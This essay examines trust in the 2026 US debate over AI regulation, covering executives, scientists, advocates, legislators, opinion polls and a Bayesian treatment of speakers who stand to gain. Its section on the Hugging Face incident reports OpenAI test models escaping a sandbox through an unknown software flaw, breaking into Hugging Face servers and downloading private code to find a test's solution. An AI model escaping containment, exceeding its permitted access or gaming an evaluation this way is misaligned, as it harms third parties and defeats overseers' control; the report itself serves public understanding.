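# Trust and credibility in the AI safety debate: who calls for regulation and who is believed

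## Who takes part in the argument over AI regulation

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means the legal duties governments place on the companies that build and sell AI systems. Much of it is still undecided in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but Congress has not passed a general one. In September 2026, the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord on AI with President Donald Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

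The people who want binding rules include chief executives whose own companies would be bound by them, scientists who invented the underlying methods, campaigners, and legislators of both parties. Much of what they warn about has not happened yet, so voters and senators cannot check the claims directly and instead judge the speaker's credibility. Credibility is how far listeners believe a person, which depends on how expert and how trustworthy that person seems to them. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, found broad agreement that the industry needs oversight, but little trust in either the companies or the safety advocates who came from them.

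### The groups and what each stands to gain

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train the most capable models, and several of their leaders now call for legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the whole field in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In November he listed what he wants a law to include: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, employee-level access for outside evaluators, limits on the use of AI to build more capable AI, and measures to control the pace of development (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

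Critics answer that such rules would suit the companies that propose them. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, speaks of "regulatory capture", regulation that ends up serving the regulated firms, for example by keeping competitors out. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown on the leading companies' terms could preserve their lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI made its demand, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) pointed out. Olson put Anthropic's fundraising target at $100 billion.

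Employees and former employees know the systems firsthand. In June 2024 a group from OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in a letter for the right to voice concerns about risk without reprisal, and another employees' letter followed in July 2026. Current employees often own shares, so a warning may cost them money, or may advertise the product's power. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work at many safety organisations, Olson reports, and competitors of those two companies doubt that such organisations are independent.

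The most prominent academic scientists in the debate are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. They want proof of safety before companies build systems much more capable than today's. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, quotes one of the field's "godfathers" as wanting AI handled like medicine or aviation, where products need official approval before the public uses them. Professors usually have less money at stake than executives, but sceptics can still point to the prominence and research grants that alarm may bring. University and company research also overlap in this field, and some of its leading scientists built their best-known systems while employed by companies.

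AI safety advocates press for action mainly against catastrophic risks, including the loss of human control over AI. The most visible organisation is the Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Some newer groups go further. Irreplaceable, which modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law. Critics cited by Olson say that some safety advocates' work lacks substance and dwells on the probability of doomsday. They also say the field depends on a small circle of donors concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Advocates and AI companies are less closely allied than they were. *Anthropic hits pause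 on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism of Anthropic from the safety community.

AI ethics researchers stress existing harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, and want rules for the systems that companies and governments use now. They have argued with safety researchers over which harms deserve attention first. An opponent could say they have a professional interest, since talk of extinction competes with their work for grants, press coverage and lawmakers' time. Consumer and progressive organisations such as Public Citizen also emphasise corporate responsibility, as does the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, published in The Contrarian, the institute argues that AI is a product and that talk of rogue agents with their own motives draws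 attention away from the companies that make it.

The opponents of regulation include accelerationists, who hold that companies should develop AI faster and with few restrictions, and a looser set of investors and executives who dislike particular proposals. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft favour open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Chinese start-ups made most of the best open-weight models. Some American businesses run these models to save money and to protect themselves against the frontier companies, so restricting Chinese models would raise those businesses' costs. These opponents have interests too, although the phrase "regulatory capture" casts suspicion only on supporters of regulation.

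The politicians do not divide cleanly by party. Trump encourages the industry to police itself and resists anything that might slow it, since he regards AI as vital to international competition and the stock market. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, notes that this position puts him at odds with much of his party. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal are pressing for a vote on a joint bill. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has made the furthest-reaching proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most mental tasks.

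Politicians in this argument stand to gain votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Democrats won both chambers in those elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to use their majorities to investigate the industry. Legislators who warn about AI may well be sincere, but they no longer take a large political risk by doing so.

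### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

Three public appeals gave the debate its vocabulary and many of its familiar names. The first, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large pools of computing power. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute also advertised the support of Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The total has since passed 31,000.

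Silicon Valley did not heed the letter's call for a pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). A few months after signing, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, which gave anyone who doubted the motives behind the letter an easy example.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. David Silver and Ilya Sutskever, who had built famous systems at those laboratories, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement named no law, limit or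 regulator, so an executive could sign it without accepting any rule. It immediately drew suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

The third appeal, also from the Future of Life Institute, went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates its launch to 22 October 2025. The organisers had clearly looked for signatories from different camps. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, but also Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired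 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute's list of notable signatories includes no sitting head of a frontier company. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a warning about AI's dangers in 2023, but this appeal would have forbidden something their companies were trying to build.

Signature totals are weak evidence of anything beyond publicity. An undated copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another organisation's petition. The institute's page of open letters gives a total of 134,015, which may be a later count. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, says it verified its signatories by email or personal contact.

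### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code, to look for the solution to the test. Hundreds of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, took part. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI named its own models five days later. OpenAI published its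 full technical report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarizes the report, says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call had let the test continue.

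Until then, the case for regulation had relied heavily on forecasts. Now there was an event that both the company responsible and its victim confirmed, and Anthropic and Meta soon said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The incident shows that a leading company failed to contain its own models and was slow to act on the signs, which is much easier to establish than a prediction. It does not settle whether AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete an evaluation, with their usual safeguards weakened.

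Each group used the breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face to support its own proposal. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that dozens of public interest organisations and academics called the breach "a historic inflection point" in a letter to Congress and traced it to OpenAI's own decisions about capabilities and test design. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited it when they introduced a bill to make developers install "kill switches". Jay Obernolte, another Republican, cited it as a reason to give more resources to the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The three state legislators who wrote the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to negotiate a pact on pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can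 keep up, and to have outside parties verify it.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, took a different view. He praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said that AI safety needs open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*, on the conservative site Townhall, that by September Delangue was arguing that existing cyber laws are probably enough. Delangue also has a commercial interest, since his company's business is sharing open models.

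### Trust, belief and support for a policy

Delangue accepts every important fact about the breach and still sees no need for a new body of law. Trusting a person, believing a claim and supporting a policy are separate judgements. Someone who trusts Amodei expects him to be honest and to know his subject. Someone who believes his claim accepts, for instance, that AI systems may soon build their own successors. Someone who supports his policy wants a law that limits how fast companies let that happen. Trust makes belief easier and belief makes support easier, but a listener can trust Amodei without believing his claim, believe the claim without supporting the policy, or support the policy for other reasons.

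In September, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term, but objected that he did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". He was worried about who would hold power under the new rules, so further proof of Amodei's honesty would not reassure him.

After the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in December about Nvidia and China, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that his conduct showed why "he cannot be trusted" and concluded that Congress has an obligation to legislate. Warren treats distrust of an executive as a reason to pass a law, while Sacks treats distrust as a reason not to, because he suspects the companies of wanting to write the rules themselves. Which argument a listener accepts depends on whether they expect regulation to restrain the companies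 or to serve them, and a poll that finds low trust in AI companies cannot show which its respondents expect.

Isabelle Freiling, who studies communication at the University of Utah, takes a middle position. In KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race, politicians and groups call*, she compared the AI industry with the oil industry, saying nobody would let Exxon decide how to regulate oil. She objects to leaving the decision to people with conflicts of interest. She wants regulation, and a broad public debate to make it legitimate.

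Opinion polls also need careful reading. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI has been developing too fast. This is a belief about the world. In the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% said that no one should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is support for a policy, and the survey comes from an organisation that campaigns for it. Neither figure measures how much people trust Amodei, Hinton or the institute.

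## Whom the public trusts on AI

### Company leaders

Most Americans say they have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 45% had no trust at all in these leaders and 29% had "not so much", for a total of 74%. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

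Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports a similar result for a broader question. In November, 33% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence that technology company leaders would act in the public's best interests. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) gives the full breakdown: 4% had a great deal of confidence, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none. Complete distrust was about half as common as in the Quinnipiac poll, perhaps partly because "technology company leaders" includes the heads of Apple and Amazon, while Quinnipiac asked only about AI companies.

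On the same Pew question, three-quarters of adults had confidence in the military, 71% in police officers, 56% in religious leaders and 52% in journalists. Business leaders in general got 38%, five points more than technology leaders. Pew asked about these two groups in separate random halves of its sample, and the technology half, 1,754 people, had a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the gap is a little more than chance would usually produce. Elected officials got 32%, effectively the same as technology leaders, although Pew describes technology leaders as ranking below the other groups.

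Voters view some large technology companies favourably but not their chief executives. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters on 2–4 May for the consultancy Veleonis, which published the results in *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Positive views of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft exceeded negative ones by an average of 20 points. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Musk's X and xAI, negative views exceeded positive ones by 20 to 42 points. All eight chief executives were viewed more negatively than positively, including those of the four popular companies. Asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none or were unsure, and 10% chose Google, the highest share for any company.

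In August Amodei wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that had developed over decades. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reports that he thought public relations would not fix this but that actually curing cancer might help. The Veleonis survey supports him only in part, because voters like Microsoft and Apple, which a general distrust of technology companies would also have hurt. Voters may be distinguishing companies whose products they have used for years from companies they know mainly through social media or news about AI.

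British figures fit that reading. A YouGov survey from autumn 2026, described in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, found that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. The share was lower for energy utilities (54%), arms manufacturers (52%) and large technology companies (50%), but higher for social media companies (64%). Among people who use AI daily, 41% had a favourable view of AI companies and 34% an unfavourable one, while 76% of people who never use it had an unfavourable view. TechRadar concludes that exposure changes opinion, but the survey cannot establish this, because people who dislike AI companies may avoid their products.

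### Why Amodei and Altman change places

Two polls from the summer of 2026 ranked the best-known executives, and Amodei ranked above Altman in one and below him in the other. In the Veleonis survey of voters, Amodei had a net score of −33 and Altman −51. Nadella scored −3, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came last with −66.

The business channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), 35% trusted Nadella, 31% Altman, 30% Musk, 29% Zuckerberg, 26% Sundar Pichai of Google and 24% Amodei. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of the data analysis company Palantir came last, with 21% and 19%. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) gives the sample size as 1,088. The margin of error for a simple random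 sample of that size would be about three points, so the seven-point gap between Altman and Amodei is probably not due to chance.

The samples differ most obviously in age. Registered voters are on average much older than the CNBC respondents, who were no older than 34 and have grown up with different products. The questions also differed. A net score reflects a general opinion of the man, including his wealth, politics and other companies, while CNBC asked only about responsible conduct on AI.

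Name recognition may matter even more, because it works in opposite directions in the two polls. In the CNBC results, trust and distrust add up to 100% (35% and 65% for Nadella, 19% and 81% for Karp), so there is no separate category for people who had never heard of the man. Someone who does not recognise Amodei's name has little reason to report trusting him and probably counts as distrustful. In a net score, a person without an opinion counts on neither side and pulls the result towards zero.

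How well known people are can greatly affect how trusted they look in a poll. Suppose everyone knows executive A, but only half the public knows executive B. Of the people who know each man, one in four trusts him and the rest distrust him. A's net score is 25 minus 75, or −50, and B's is 12.5 minus 37.5, or −25, so B looks much better. If the pollster instead allows only yes or no, and everyone who has never heard of B says no, A gets 25% and B gets 12.5%. B now looks much worse, although the people who know the two men trust them equally.

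Amodei is probably less familiar than Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT. Zuckerberg's results also suggest that familiarity matters. He is widely known, and he ranked last of eight among voters but fourth of nine among young people. Without recognition figures for each executive, the role of familiarity remains an inference, and age could produce the same pattern.

The two rankings provide little evidence of how the public received Amodei's campaign for regulation, because both predate his September essay on slowing the field. Co/efficient interviewed voters in May, and CNBC published its results in mid-August.

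### Government, scientists and independent overseers

Voters have little confidence in AI companies, or in Congress to supervise them. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, while 83% did not trust Congress to regulate it responsibly, so at least 41% held both views. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 57% of registered voters said that the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress.

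Americans trust scientists far more than technology leaders. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (January 2026) reports that 77% of adults trust scientists at least a fair amount to act in the public's best interests. When Pew later asked the same about technology leaders, the share was 44 points lower. Trust in scientists has fallen from 87% in April 2020, mostly because Republicans lost confidence during the pandemic. It is now 65% among Republicans and 90% among Democrats.

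Pew's 77% figure is for scientists in general, so it does not necessarily apply in full to Hinton or Bengio. Respondents could as easily have had doctors or climate researchers in mind as computer scientists. They might also judge some AI scientists as industry figures if they knew those scientists had spent years at AI companies. The result is better evidence that being called a scientist makes a speaker more credible than that the public trusts any particular scientist on AI.

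In the poll that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette Insights interviewed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The result shows that many people accept scientific agreement as a condition for developing superintelligence, but not that they would choose scientists over elected officials to enforce that condition.

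Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of the research institute RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026). They first asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest rating and 78% gave at least a six.

The RAND researchers asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose one of the actual arrangements, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government each received moderate support.

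Sargent and colleagues find it striking that so many Americans chose multinational partnerships, because most of the same respondents also wanted their country to lead the world in AI. In the survey, 72% rated American leadership at six or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. The two partnerships may appeal to respondents because each divides control among several parties, so someone who distrusts both companies and government does not have to give either one full control.

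The survey design allows other interpretations. The researchers treat "none of the above" as the answer of people without an opinion, but someone who distrusts every institution on the list could also choose it. The first question mentioned a non-profit organisation as a possible overseer, but the second did not include one among its options, nor a panel of scientists or an independent regulator. "Manage and operate" also means more than supervision, so a person could want the government to inspect OpenAI's models without wanting it to run them.

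Many people support independent oversight of AI when polls offer it as an option. In the CNBC poll, 40% of young adults wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet "independent safety standards", even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed this. The word "independent" probably adds to the appeal. Respondents could take it to mean independent of the companies, of politicians or of both, and a law would have to specify who writes the standards and who appoints the inspectors.

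### Distrusted leaders and a popular slowdown

More than half of adults in one poll supported slowing AI development, despite the public's low trust in the company leaders who asked for it. By mid-September 2026 Amodei had called for a slower pace of development and Altman had agreed in principle. Reuters and Ipsos then surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight. Of those surveyed, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The remaining third were unsure or did not answer.

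Support was even higher on Quinnipiac's question, which offered four options. Stopping development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety drew 30%, and slowing down drew 47%. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% favoured the present pace and 5% a faster one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also describes a public that wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

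In the Quinnipiac poll, most of the support came from people who distrusted the leaders. Of all adults, 74% distrusted the leaders and 77% wanted to stop or slow down, so at least 51% must have held both views. That is more than two-thirds of those who distrusted the leaders. By the same calculation, at least 60% of adults both distrusted the leaders and supported independent standards.

The most likely reason is that people wanted restraint before the executives asked for it. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The Future of Life Institute's poll is even older. Amodei's essay endorsed a position that most of the public already held, so people could agree with him without trusting him.

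Distrust of AI companies can also be a good reason to want them to go more slowly, whoever proposes it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

The RAND survey provides some statistical evidence for this link. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit regression, which estimates how a characteristic changes the odds of choosing each answer instead of a reference answer, in this case "none of the above". They controlled for sex, age, income and views on American and Chinese leadership. The table below converts their coefficients into percentage changes in the odds for each additional point a respondent gave to the importance of monitoring.

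| Preferred manager of advanced AI | Change in the odds per additional point |
|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% |
| US government | +12% |
| Public-private partnership | no clear change |
| Private firms | −9% |
| No oversight | −27% |
| Foreign government | −31% |

The people who most wanted monitoring were less inclined to leave advanced AI to private firms. The effect of a single point on the scale is small, but a nine-point difference cuts the odds of choosing private firms by more than half. The effect is only just statistically significant. The regression cannot establish whether distrust of companies leads people to want monitoring or whether a third attitude produces both, but it does count against the idea that support for oversight depends on trust in the companies.

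None of these surveys can show how much the executives' request itself helped or hurt support for a slowdown. To measure that, a researcher would have to describe the same slowdown to randomly chosen groups, with Amodei's name for some and without it for others. Support for "slowing down" is also not the same as support for Amodei's proposals. The Reuters/Ipsos question did not specify who would set the pace or whether the leading companies would keep their lead, and investors such as Baker and Gurley object on those points.

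### What moved during 2026

American opinion of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026, but much of the measured change came before the summer. The next table lists questions that pollsters asked more than once. The earlier Quinnipiac results come from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) asks each year how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Public Citizen's list of AI polls includes two voter surveys by the progressive pollster Data for Progress.

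| What respondents said | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | Bloomberg Government; Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | 69% (2025) | 74% (March 2026) | The Decoder |
| AI will hurt the economy (voters) | 37% (December 2025) | 46% (February 2026) | Public Citizen |
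| They trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | Gallup |
| AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The Straits Times |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humankind (voters) | about 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | CNA |
| They have confidence in scientists | 76% (a year earlier) | 77% (published January 2026) | Pew Research Center |

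Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm hardly changed between March and September 2026, although the Hugging Face breach and the executives' call for a slowdown both happened in those months. The share of voters who feared losing control of AI was also about the same as in August 2025, almost a year before the breach. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for negative impact rose three points from August to September, to its highest level since the series began in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the rise could be chance.

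The breach may have strengthened views that people already held, but these averages show little sign that it worried many people who were not worried before.

Gallup's question comes closest of these to tracking trust in companies over time, though it covers every business that uses AI, not just those that develop it. The four-point fall is modest, and trust remains somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Young adults account for much of the decline. unwire.hk cites Gallup figures showing that the share of people aged 18 to 29 with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year. In the RAND regression, based on interviews from spring 2025, members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, were already much less likely than any older generation to choose private firms to run advanced AI.

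### How far the polls can be trusted

Some of the organisations behind these surveys have a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the ban that its poll found popular. Veleonis advises business leaders on politics and public opinion, so companies worried about distrust are potential clients. Public Citizen campaigns for tighter rules, and its collection favours polls that show alarm. Polls from sponsors without such a stake also found support for regulation. Quinnipiac University found 86% in favour of independent standards, and in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

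Wording does more damage to the precision of the results than sponsorship does. Three polls in 2026 asked what AI does to society:

- YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* (2026) reports that 43% called the effect negative and 29% positive, in a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March.
- Reuters and Ipsos found 39% negative and 11% positive in September. The other half were not sure or did not answer.
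- ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found 57% who called AI bad for society and 42% who called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Ipsos conducted the last two polls within weeks of each other, so opinion cannot have changed that much between them. Almost everyone in the ABC poll took a side, while half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents did not. Many Americans probably have no settled view and will lean one way or the other when pressed to choose.

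Fear of extinction is just as sensitive to phrasing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. When Reuters and Ipsos asked voters whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, 62% said yes. The ABC poll asked people to rate the risk of human extinction, and 33% called it high. These results can be compatible, since a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think is unlikely. Advocates who quote only the 73%, or sceptics who quote only the 33%, are using real data selectively.

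Statements that respondents can only accept or reject create another problem, because some people tend to agree with anything that sounds reasonable. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) tested opposite statements about AI in science and technology. It found that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that this use of AI would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is sensible to hold both views, but a survey with only the first statement would have made the public look more hostile than it is. In a similar pair on Public Citizen's list, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance.

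People also find a safeguard easier to support when the question mentions no drawbacks. RAND's question about monitoring mentioned none, whereas Quinnipiac told people that independent standards might slow development. Quinnipiac also found that 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation, although 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. None of these questions mentioned higher prices, lost jobs or a delayed medical treatment, which opponents of a real bill would bring up.

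Sampling is a smaller concern than question wording, but it still matters. Pew recruits its panel at random, as does Ipsos, whose panel the ABC poll used. YouGov's American respondents come from a panel that people choose to join, and YouGov weights them to resemble the population. Stated margins of error cover only chance variation, not errors caused by a biased panel or a leading question.

Finally, polls that measure support do not measure how much people care. In the November exit poll, 56% of voters gave weight to AI and data centers, but this does not establish a mandate for regulation. The question joined two subjects, and data centers anger people for reasons that have little to do with the safety of AI models. When the Veleonis survey asked voters about data centers, about half named electricity, water or other environmental costs. When voters in that survey described how AI might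 help or harm them, 34% mentioned job losses and 32% misinformation. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers. A legislator could address most of those worries with lower electricity bills or help for displaced workers, without voting on the testing and pacing rules that Amodei and the safety advocates want.

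## How listeners judge a speaker who stands to gain

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, most listeners could not check his reasons, but they could consider his motives. He might have seen something alarming at Anthropic, or he might have expected a slowdown to protect his company's lead. Someone who suspects the commercial motive will probably discount the warning. To discount a claim is to believe it less because the speaker gains if others believe it.

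Listeners can reasonably discount a claim somewhat when the speaker stands to gain from it, but they can easily discount it too much. The right amount depends on whether the speaker would have made the same claim if the danger were small.

### How far a call for regulation should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the adjustment should be. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. When a speaker calls for a rule, the listener's odds that the rule is justified change as follows:

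odds after the call = odds before the call × (chance of the call if the rule is justified ÷ chance of the call if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the speaker is equally likely to call for the rule in either case, so the call carries no information.

In an invented example, a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger from advanced AI justifies a certain rule. A professor with nothing to gain or lose would call for the rule 80% of the time if it is justified and 10% of the time if it is not. If the professor calls for the rule, the likelihood ratio is 8, so the senator's odds rise from 0.43 to 3.43 and the senator's belief rises to about 77%.

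Suppose an executive makes the same call, and the rule would benefit his company. He would ask for it 90% of the time if it is justified, but also 60% of the time if it is not. The ratio of those two rates is only 1.5, so the senator's belief rises to about 39%. If the rule would instead cost the company money, the executive might ask for it 50% of the time if it is justified and 2% of the time if it is not. The ratio is then 25, and the senator's belief rises to about 91%.

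| Speaker | Calls for the rule if justified | Calls for it if not | Likelihood ratio | Senator's belief after a call | Senator's belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral professor | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% | 9% |
| Executive who gains | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| Executive who loses | 50% | 2% | 25 | 91% | 18% |

The executive who gains need not be lying. People find it easy to believe in a rule that suits them, and a sincere executive could still reach 60%. If an executive who would profit from a rule does not ask for it, the senator has good reason to doubt that it is needed. Silence from an executive who would lose is weaker evidence, because he would often keep quiet even if the rule were needed.

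A speaker can be uninformative even with no money at stake. If a campaigner would demand the rule whatever the facts were, the demand has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does the objection of an investor who would oppose every rule. The senator learns nothing from hearing either of them again, even though their honesty is not in question.

Several interested speakers can together provide good evidence if they reach their views independently. Five such executives with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 7.6, almost as high as that of the one neutral professor. But the heads of AI companies read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and share many commercial interests, so the combined ratio for five of them is much lower.

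Some people go further than discounting a company's warning and treat it as a sign that the danger is not real. This makes sense only if the company is more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true. A strong selfish motive is not enough, because it makes the company more likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, which only weakens the warning as evidence. Real danger would also have to make the company less willing to speak. A company might, for example, play up remote dangers while hiding a flaw in a product it is about to sell.

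### Whether a warning helps or hurts an AI company

The example assumes that the senator knows whether the executive would gain or lose. With AI companies, people disagree about exactly this.

A warning can help a company by advertising how powerful its product is. It may also attract investors and staff, or lead to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. But it can frighten customers, give lawyers something to quote in a lawsuit, and encourage legislators to pass stricter rules than the company wanted.

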